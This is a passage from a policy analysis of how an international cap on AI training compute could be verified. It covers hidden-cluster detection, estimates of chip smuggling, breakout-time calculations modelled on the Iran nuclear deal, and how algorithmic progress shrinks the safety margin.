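All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain and say that concealment needs more investigation. A site in that range could perform 10^26 FLOP in one to ten months.

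A violator could also spread the work over several smaller sites. Baker and colleagues warn that progress in such decentralised training makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective. They expect two methods that don't depend on the size of a building to keep working: whistleblower programmes and checks on who holds each chip from the factory onwards. Suppliers' sales records can also help, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips.

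Human sources may be the best way to find small sites. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews, as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. A covert programme needs engineers who know how to train large models, and any of them could reveal it. But a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents, so this method also weakens as the violation shrinks, though more gradually than satellite surveillance.

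Under MIRI's 16-H100 rule, an undeclared cluster above that size is a violation before it trains anything, so the other parties can start looking while the violator is still moving chips and installing equipment. This may give them months more to find it.

### How many chips could be hidden

Public records could miss a large covert programme. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary firms that nobody has asked about their holdings.

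Chip smuggling gives more direct evidence of what can escape control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

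Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. The first starts from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, according to indictments and news investigations, and corrects for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000. They are reassuringly close, but some of the same chips may appear in the evidence for both.

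The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80% (the upper limit is 60% in a footnote). It chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The smuggled chips reached China through many intermediaries, and the buyers had no reason to hide them from their own government, since selling them is legal there. China could declare these chips if it joined an agreement, so they are not equivalent to hidden chips. The estimate mainly shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can evade controls that one government imposes against another's interests. A jointly run system with inspectors at the chip factories should miss fewer.

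*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on covert projects assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's countermeasures. With 80% confidence, the project expects that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the agreement without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

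Even these small shares amount to a lot of compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the shares would have been roughly 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes about 200 million by the start of 2029, when the same shares would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

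The project nevertheless thinks that its agreement would leave plenty of time. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the parties could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a covert programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. In ten years, 200,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. The project must therefore believe that developing such a system, including the research behind it, takes at least that much compute. If the danger level were 10^26 FLOP, the same hidden chips would be an immediate threat, so whether the estimate of hidden chips is reassuring depends on the assumed danger level.

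### How the chance of detection grows with time

To choose a margin, negotiators would want to know how likely inspectors are to find a violation within a week, a month or a year. Very few published figures show this. Kimpson and colleagues give detection rates after an hour, six hours and a day, but only for one method at simulated declared sites.

Most of the available estimates for hidden sites do not cover how long detection takes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of a detectable site, and Epoch AI estimates the share of smuggling that comes to light, but neither gives a time. The AI Futures Project's estimate comes closest because it concerns a year of diversion, but it does not cover how quickly the other side would find the chips afterwards. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that its combination of methods makes it "highly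 unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret, but it gives no probability. Any figure for the chance of finding a hidden site within six months is therefore currently a guess.

Confirming a violation may take longer than finding the first sign of one. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand access to a site it suspects. If the accused state cooperates, inspectors could count the chips and check the records within days. If it refuses, the other parties have to decide whether the refusal is enough evidence of a violation.

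Confirming a suspected violation can take years, as a nuclear case shows. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria. The United States published its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor in April 2008, and IAEA inspectors visited once, that June. Syria had cleared the site by then and refused further access. The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Individual governments had reached this conclusion much earlier from their own intelligence, so the response delay depends partly on whose confirmation is required.

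Chip smuggling has followed a similar pattern. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, with at least $510 million worth reaching China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the hold officials put on shipments to that company and the indictment that made the allegations public. It also observes that smuggled shipments are easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals the earlier ones. Discovering shipments afterward helps in estimating totals, but enforcing a cap on training compute requires finding the run before it ends.

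### Why states may refuse faster detection

Continuous meters, resident inspectors and short-notice visits would all shorten the delay, but governments may refuse them because the same access reveals secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman published in 2020 to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even if mutual restraint would leave both better off.

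The conflict between inspection and secrecy is sharpest where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn trade secrets. Daley places data centres between the two. They are easy to see once identified, but a single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checked whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

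Even a power meter reveals something about a laboratory's work. The rhythm it records varies with the size of the model, the hardware and how the operator divides the work among chips, so a rival could learn a good deal from a long record. The inspected state also has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from stored data.

Satellites can photograph any country without its consent, but they are reliable only for large sites. Aircraft need access to airspace, electricity records require the cooperation of utilities, and challenge inspections require the consent of the suspected state. Unless an insider reports the violation, the smaller it is, the more its discovery depends on access that the violator can refuse.

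The amount of access needed is partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

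Daley expects the same dispute over compute, and thinks it could be self-reinforcing. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis of the data does not necessarily help, because it makes both verification and spying more effective.

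Daley's main remedy is monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state complied, and that lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few small verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" that this would work against a determined government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy changes now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

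An international group of scientists spent two decades on such preparation, developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that an equivalent for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles. If governments had to rely on monthly visits in the meantime, a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP between visits.

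## Calculating the margin from detection time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is the clearest precedent for deriving a limit from the time needed to respond. It limited how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep. The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period analysts call breakout time. A similar calculation is possible for a compute cap, with chips in place of centrifuges.

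### The one-year standard in the Iran deal

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion, and weapons normally use uranium with at least 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. How long this takes, known as the breakout time, depends on the number of centrifuges, their efficiency, and how much partly enriched uranium the operator has to start with. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a former American nuclear security official compares these quantities to sliders. Negotiators can let one rise without changing the breakout time if they lower another.

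The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015, set out where the sliders would go.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enrich uranium |
| Low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | at least 1 year, for at least 10 years |

Other combinations would have given the same time. *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Einhorn 2014), a Brookings Institution paper, reports estimates that Iran would have needed about six months with 6,000 first-generation centrifuges and 1,500 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5%. Cutting the stock to 500 kg would have doubled that to a year, and so would cutting the centrifuges to 2,000 while keeping the stock at 1,500 kg. Some limits on the stock would have achieved almost nothing. About 1,200 kg of the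 gas is enough for one bomb, so a limit of 5,000 kg would have delayed the first bomb no more than a limit of 2,000 kg.

The choice of one year was political. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the figure's first prominent mention to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said that a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility. Chin and Lincy objected that a year was too short for new sanctions to work, so the standard made sense only if somebody was prepared to use force. Einhorn expected governments to first try steps that could take many months, including clarifying ambiguous evidence, private diplomacy, a referral to the UN Security Council and new sanctions. He concluded that there was no definite answer to how long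 breakout time should be, and that a shorter time could be enough if Iran expected others to catch it early and punish it severely.

The estimate also depended on how efficient the centrifuges were assumed to be. According to The Washington Institute, an American think tank, the United States assumed that each centrifuge produced 0.9 to 1.0 units of enrichment work a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66. On Iran's figure, the same 5,060 centrifuges would have taken roughly 40 to 50% longer. The safety margin for a compute cap depends in the same way on assumed chip utilisation. Negotiators who are unsure of it should assume a high value, since overestimating a violator's efficiency only makes the limit safer.

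The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the one-year figure assumed Iran would pursue a bomb at its declared facilities, although the American government had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls the secret route "sneak-out". The limits on centrifuges and uranium slowed an open breakout, and inspectors were supposed to catch a secret one. The deal is effectively no longer in force, but the distinction also applies to compute. In an open breakout, a state can use every chip on its territory, whereas a covert programme has only the chips it can hide.

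### The cap that a given delay requires

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies the idea of breakout time to AI and lists estimating it as an open problem. A simple estimate requires four quantities. Except where a source is named, the formulas and worked numbers below are plain arithmetic, not findings from the literature.

Let F be the danger level and L the cap, both in FLOP. Let C be the violator's capacity in FLOP a year, and T the total delay in years, from the start of the violation to an action that stops it. A violator who has just crossed the cap still has to perform F − L operations, so

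time left = (F − L) / C

As a share of the whole run, the time left is 1 − L/F. A safety margin of 2 leaves 50% of the run, a margin of 10 leaves 90%, and a margin of 100 leaves 99%. The cap gives enough time if the time left is longer than T. Rearranging that condition gives the smallest margin that works:

safety margin > 1 / (1 − CT/F)

The term CT/F is the share of the dangerous run that the violator can complete during the delay. For a danger level of 10^26 FLOP and a violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, who needs 289 days for the whole run, the formula gives these margins:

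| Total delay | Share of the run completed in that time | Smallest sufficient margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 63% | 2.7 |
| 9 months | 95% | 19 |
| 10 months | 105% | none |

A small margin is enough for most of this range. The required margin rises steeply as the delay approaches the length of the run, and no cap helps once the delay exceeds that length. If negotiators need a margin of 100 to cover the delay alone, they have almost no room for error and would do better to shorten the delay or reduce the number of chips a violator could use.

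#### When the clock starts

The formula counts detection time from when a run crosses the cap, which suits a declared site where training is legal up to that point. It is too pessimistic for a hidden site if the agreement also bans undeclared chips, as Scher and colleagues propose for clusters larger than 16 H100s, because the violation then begins earlier, when somebody diverts the chips.

If the violator needs a time P to move the chips, install them and start training, the other parties have P + F/C to detect the violation. The cap no longer appears in the expression because the entire run is illegal. Suppose a violator diverts 20,000 H100-equivalents and takes six months to prepare. Training to 10^26 FLOP takes another 145 days, so the other parties have almost 11 months, more than twice the length of the run.

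This extra time is not guaranteed, because a state that expects an agreement can hide chips and build the site before the agreement takes effect. Training can then start on the same day the hidden chips become illegal, so P is zero. The other parties then have only the length of the run in which to detect it, along with any evidence they gathered earlier.

### How many hidden chips an agreement can tolerate

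With a cap far below the danger level, F − L is nearly equal to F. The condition for having enough time then becomes a limit on the violator's capacity:

C < F / T

This may be the most useful form for negotiators, because it gives the size of the hidden stock that inspectors must be able to rule out. The table converts that stock to H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, assuming training starts as soon as the violation does.

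| Total delay | Danger level 10^25 | Danger level 10^26 | Danger level 10^27 | Danger level 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 41,000 | 410,000 | 4.1 million | 41 million |
| 1 month | 9,500 | 95,000 | 950,000 | 9.5 million |
| 6 months | 1,600 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 year | 790 | 7,900 | 79,000 | 790,000 |

If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the other parties need a year to find and stop a covert programme, they can tolerate about 7,900 hidden H100s. If they need only a month, they can tolerate about 95,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 7,900 is slightly below the size at which satellites begin to find data centres reliably, so parties that need a year would have to use other methods, such as informants or chip records. If the chips run at 60% utilisation instead of 40%, the tolerable number for a one-year delay falls from 7,900 to 5,300.

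The smallest cluster that MIRI's treaty regulates, 16 H100s, is far below these limits. At 40% utilisation, it would need about five years to reach the treaty's cap and about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A single cluster of this size is therefore harmless unless the danger level is very low. Such clusters are worth regulating because a violator could combine many of them. About 500 would provide the 7,900 H100s needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year.

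With a hidden stock of 500,000 H100s, a covert programme would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six days, too soon for any inspection system that relies on visits and diplomacy. The same chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^28 FLOP. Commenters on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the AI 2040 scenario, discuss a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before any allowance for detection. That many chips would take about two days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about six months to reach 10^28.

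Splitting the chips among several sites slows a violator down, but perhaps not by much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supposes that spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres makes a run 30% more expensive. A state would readily pay that. If the increase came entirely from longer training, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 38 days instead of 29. The other parties would have nine more days to detect the run, but they would have to look for sites with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000.

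### Open breakout

When a state leaves the agreement openly, the detection delay falls to almost nothing because everyone can see it turn the inspectors away. But since the state no longer has to hide anything, its capacity grows from its hidden chips to the whole declared stock under its control.

At 40% utilisation, the world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents in the AI Futures Project's scenario would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 21 minutes and 10^28 in about 35 hours. These figures are lower bounds on the time needed, because no state would control the whole stock and nobody knows how to train one model on so many chips. But even 1% of the stock, 2 million H100-equivalents, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours.

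Lowering the cap helps very little. With 2 million H100-equivalents, a violator passes a cap of 10^25 FLOP after three and a half hours and a cap of 10^24 FLOP after about 20 minutes, so the lower cap adds only about three hours of warning. A cap on the size of training runs therefore gives practically no protection against open breakout by a state with a large stock of chips. To get a month's warning at a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, the parties would have to ensure that no state could quickly switch more than about 95,000 H100s to prohibited training.

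The Iran nuclear deal addressed this problem by limiting the number of centrifuges. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and put the surplus in storage monitored by the IAEA. An AI agreement could likewise limit how many chips each party owns, or let the parties keep their chips but make the chips slow to convert to training.

One option of the second kind is to restrict the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger exchanges of data that efficient training requires. The paper also considers chips that can run models but cannot practically train them. It estimates that developing and testing such chips would take at least two years,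 and warns that a highly competent adversary could probably get around the restriction.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a facility as a last resort that remains reliable when monitoring fails, because an operator can cut the power to all its chips from one place. This works as long as the host government cooperates. A government that has expelled the inspectors can switch the power back on, so in an open breakout a control delays the run only by the time needed to undo it. If rewiring the data centres took three months, the other parties would have three months plus the length of the run to respond. If the chips needed only a new software key that the government already held, the other parties would have little more than the length of the run.

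### Detection as a matter of chance

So far T has been a fixed number, but nobody can know in advance when inspectors will find a violation. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that they have the same chance of finding it every day, however long they have already been looking. If m is the detection rate, the average time to detection is 1/m, and the chance of detecting the violation within a time t is

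P = 1 − e^(−mt)

The chance of detection within the average detection time is only 63%. Reaching 90% takes about 2.3 times the average, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 times. If inspectors need six months on average and governments need another two to respond, a plan based on the average would allow eight months. At a danger level of 10^26 FLOP, that plan could tolerate about 11,900 hidden H100s, but more than a third of violators with that many chips would finish training before anyone stopped them. To stop 90% of violators, the plan has to allow almost 16 months, which lowers the tolerable number to about 6,000.

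The formula also gives the chance of stopping a particular programme. If the response takes time R, inspectors must detect the run at least that long before it ends, so the chance is 1 − e^(−m(F/C − R)), or zero if the run is shorter than R. The next table uses a danger level of 10^26 FLOP and illustrative delays of 180 days for average detection and 60 days for the response.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Length of the run | Chance of stopping it in time |
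|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 days | 94% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 72% |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 38% |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 0% |

The table exaggerates the advantage of a large programme because it uses the same detection rate for every programme, even though larger sites are easier to find. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of chips, doubling the chips would double the rate and halve the length of the run, so the chance of detection would be the same at every size, ignoring the response delay.

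*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a study of how to verify rules on large training runs, finds almost exactly this for inspectors who regularly sample chips from a known stock. A violator who uses fewer chips for longer is less likely to have one sampled in any one round, but the run lasts through more rounds. Stretching the run to as much as 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

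That result does not apply to hidden sites, where inspectors cannot draw a sample because they do not know where the chips are. The satellite detection rate drops sharply once a site is small enough to look like an ordinary building. A violator may therefore benefit from training more slowly across several small sites.

A constant detection rate may also be the wrong assumption for a single site, because a given method may never detect some violations. The simulated power meter missed 25 of the 200 best-disguised runs. If the same share of covert programmes could escape every available method, the chance of detection would level off at 87.5% and never reach 90%. Negotiators should therefore be wary of any plan that reaches a high chance of detection only by assuming a very long search. Adding a different method, such as paying informants, could help more than extending the search.

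### What the arithmetic omits

The formulas count only the final training run, but developers also use a lot of compute on experiments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should proceed, counts both training stronger models and experimenting to find better methods as capability research, and notes that this work competes for chips with safety research and serving customers. If the final run takes only a quarter of the compute that a covert programme needs, the violator with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years instead of 289 days. The other parties cannot count on this extra time, because a violator might have run the experiments before the agreement began, run them within the permitted limits, or stolen the results.

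The number of chips that can work on one run is also limited. Each training step needs results from the one before it, so adding chips eventually stops saving time. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites public estimates of 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 50,000 to 78,000 chips. If a state breaking out openly could use only 100,000 H100s on a single run, it would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, however many chips it owned. The time available to the other parties is then between minutes and a month, depending on engineering that nobody has tried at the largest scale. Planning around the longer figure would be risky, since developers have strong commercial reasons to make larger runs work.

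A third omission favours the violator. The formula assumes that a violator starts with, at most, a model trained legally up to the cap, but some existing models used more compute than a low cap would permit. MIRI estimates that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If further training simply added to what such a model had already learned, starting from it would save a violator 5% of the compute for a run to 10^26 FLOP, or half of the compute for a run to 10^25. A government with access to a private model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP would already be halfway to 10^26.

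In these cases, the compute already used to train the best available model replaces L in the formula, and lowering the cap adds no time. Partly enriched uranium gave Iran the same kind of head start, but the deal could reduce that stock, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. But an old model may be a poor starting point if the dangerous system needs a different design, so the head start could be much smaller than these figures.

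A newly trained AI system might need more time before it gave its owner a decisive advantage. Nuclear breakout time leaves out a similar delay. It ends when a state has enough uranium for one bomb, and building the weapon takes several more months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Congressional Research Service reports that American intelligence assumed Iran could do much of the weapons work while it was still enriching uranium, and a covert AI programme could also prepare during training. A cautious negotiator would therefore count this extra time as zero.

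All these calculations hold the danger level fixed. Iran's case shows how knowledge can shorten the time a fixed limit provides. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. State Department officials later estimated that, even if Iran returned to the original limits, it would need less than a year to produce the uranium for a bomb.

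## How better algorithms use up the margin

Algorithmic progress, some of which comes from better training data, lowers the danger level while the cap stays fixed, so the safety margin shrinks by the same factor. If the danger level falls by a factor r each year, a margin of size M lasts

log M / log r years

Published estimates of r mostly lie between 2.5 and 60.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

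MIRI's draft treaty uses a factor of 3, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, let each parameter and token count for more every year, and estimated the rate of increase. According to Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a later guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and a later estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using open models.

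The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Two analyses from December 2025 include some of the gains from post-training, and both give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly factor at about 6, with a range of 2 to 50. It models capability as k × log(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes, then measured how fast b rose over time. The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. As a check, the researchers looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, but they considered it less reliable.

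MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses that direct comparison as its main method. For each of a dozen capability levels, it tracks the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach that level so far. The median rate across levels was a factor of 16 a year, the weighted average was about 60, and individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000. A commenter on the paper took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. When asked for a forecast, the commenter expected the compute needed for one test score to fall about 13-fold in a year, which is also far more than 3.

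MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up can be fast because later developers know the goal can be reached and can train on the output of the model that reached it, which is called distillation. Nobody has yet built the system that a cap is meant to prevent, so a violator would have no such model to learn from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not give access to higher ones. Factors of 16 to 60 are therefore probably too high for a danger level well above today's models. They are more relevant if the danger level is close to what the best private models can already do.

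The Epoch AI article, which does not speak for the organisation, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses a factor of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The newest figure is lower. Tadepalli pools four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, half the weight goes to an estimate of how fast the compute needed to run a model has fallen, rather than the compute needed to train one.

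### How long a margin lasts

The table applies these rates to a margin of 100. The last two columns use the earlier example in which danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the other parties need a year to find and stop a covert programme. Those parties could tolerate about 7,900 hidden H100s at the outset.

| Yearly fall in the danger level | Life of a hundredfold margin | Tolerable hidden H100s after 1 year | After 2 years |
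|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2,600 | 880 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1,300 | 220 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 790 | 79 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 500 | 31 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 130 | 2 |

An agreement can fail well before its margin is gone. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the margin is still 11 after two years, but the tolerable hidden stock has fallen to 880 H100s, far below the roughly 10,000 at which satellites reliably find sites. If they improve by a factor of 16 a year, the tolerable stock falls to 31 H100s over the same period, about twice the smallest cluster that MIRI's treaty regulates.

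Algorithmic progress also gives a violator with few chips a reason to wait. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s needs about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the danger level falls by a factor of three each year, the site's owner can leave the chips idle for two years, then train with the newer methods and finish in under 11 months. The whole project takes less than three years, and there is no training run to detect during the first two.

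### Why the rate may change under an agreement

All these rates come from years in which research effort and training compute were both growing quickly. An agreement would try to stop both.

Holding compute fixed could slow algorithmic progress considerably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained old and new model designs at small scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about a 6-fold advantage over an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. Much of the progress that other studies measured may therefore have come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales. In the paper's extrapolation to 2023 compute levels, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli calculates from this work that only a factor of 2.6 over 11 years, or about 1.09 a year,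 was independent of scale. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last about 50 years.

That figure should not reassure negotiators much. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the extrapolation, and did not test gains from better data or post-training. A cap also does not stop somebody from inventing another architecture that improves efficiency as much as the transformer did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

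A ban on research would slow progress further if people obeyed it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses informally that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because few people or investors want to risk prosecution. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The research workforce has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so cumulative research equals little more than one year of work at the current pace. At a tenth of that pace, doubling that total would take about 12 years. This is a rough extrapolation from an uncertain estimate, but it suggests that even a ban that some people broke could make a margin last considerably longer.

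AI systems that do research themselves could reverse this. Tadepalli finds that, with a fixed number of chips and people, AI-driven research sets off a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading this figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, which negotiators would also need to know. If a covert programme had such AI researchers, figures based on human effort could not be used to estimate how long the margin would last.

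### Gains after pre-training

A developer can improve a finished model with relatively little training compute. According to a list compiled by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Training early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering improved their results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would.

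These gains explain why MIRI's treaty limits post-training separately, at 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the full allowance adds only 2%. If a developer used it on a new technique worth a factor of 5 to 30, the model would perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end exceeds the danger level in the running example, but it is unlikely because the model already incorporates many such techniques and gains on tests do not always carry over to other work. If the treaty instead set a single cap of 10^24 FLOP on any new run, the developer could use ten times as much compute on post-training. Inspectors would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, because a developer could otherwise split a large run into several small ones.

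The compute used to run a model is harder to limit. MIRI's rules on approved methods cover only methods that change a model's parameters, so they do not apply to better prompts or to letting a model work for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If this trade-off works equally well in reverse, a developer who used 10 times more compute on each task could make up for a margin of somewhere between 10 and 100.

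Scher and colleagues concede that gains of this kind are an early sign that their plan may rely too heavily on training compute. They think the plan would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon. It is partly protected because longer thinking needs chips every time somebody uses the model, so a programme with a small hidden stock could run only a few copies at once.

### Lowering the cap over time

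The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as fast as the danger level falls. If that level fell by a factor of 3 a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years and about 10^22 after four, which is the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's treaty. If it fell by a factor of 16 a year, the cap would have to reach about 10^22 in 20 months. Governments that wrote such a schedule into the treaty would have to guess the rate in advance. If they guessed too low, the cap would be too high to be safe, while too high a guess would outlaw useful models unnecessarily, particularly if the research ban was working.

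Experts could instead vote to change the cap in response to evidence. MIRI's treaty would give them some evidence, because inspectors would see the code and results of legal runs above 10^22 FLOP. Its 30-day emergency reductions are quick enough for ordinary progress, since the danger level falls by 9% in 30 days if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and by 29% if they improve 60-fold. A veto would do more harm. If the United States or China blocked an extension for a year, the margin would shrink 3-fold or 60-fold at those rates. The rule would be safer if an emergency reduction stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it, but a government might not accept a limit that it could not end on its own. Experts also cannot respond to a method that its inventors keep secret.

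Neither procedure deals with a violator who ignores the cap, because lowering it does not increase the number of chips a covert programme needs. Scher and colleagues point out that the size at which clusters must be monitored has to fall as fast as the danger level. If that level fell by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 16 H100s would drop below a single H100 within three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which they doubt is possible and would consider wrong even if it were.

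### Approved methods and limits on research

The list of approved methods in MIRI's treaty is meant to keep new methods off the computers that inspectors watch. A group that made a discovery on a few hidden chips could not use it on the much larger declared stock. MIRI acknowledges that large hidden clusters would remain a problem, because no inspector checks the code there. Better data is also hard to regulate. It may account for much of recent progress, according to Epoch AI, and Scher notes that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before inspectors can rely on them.

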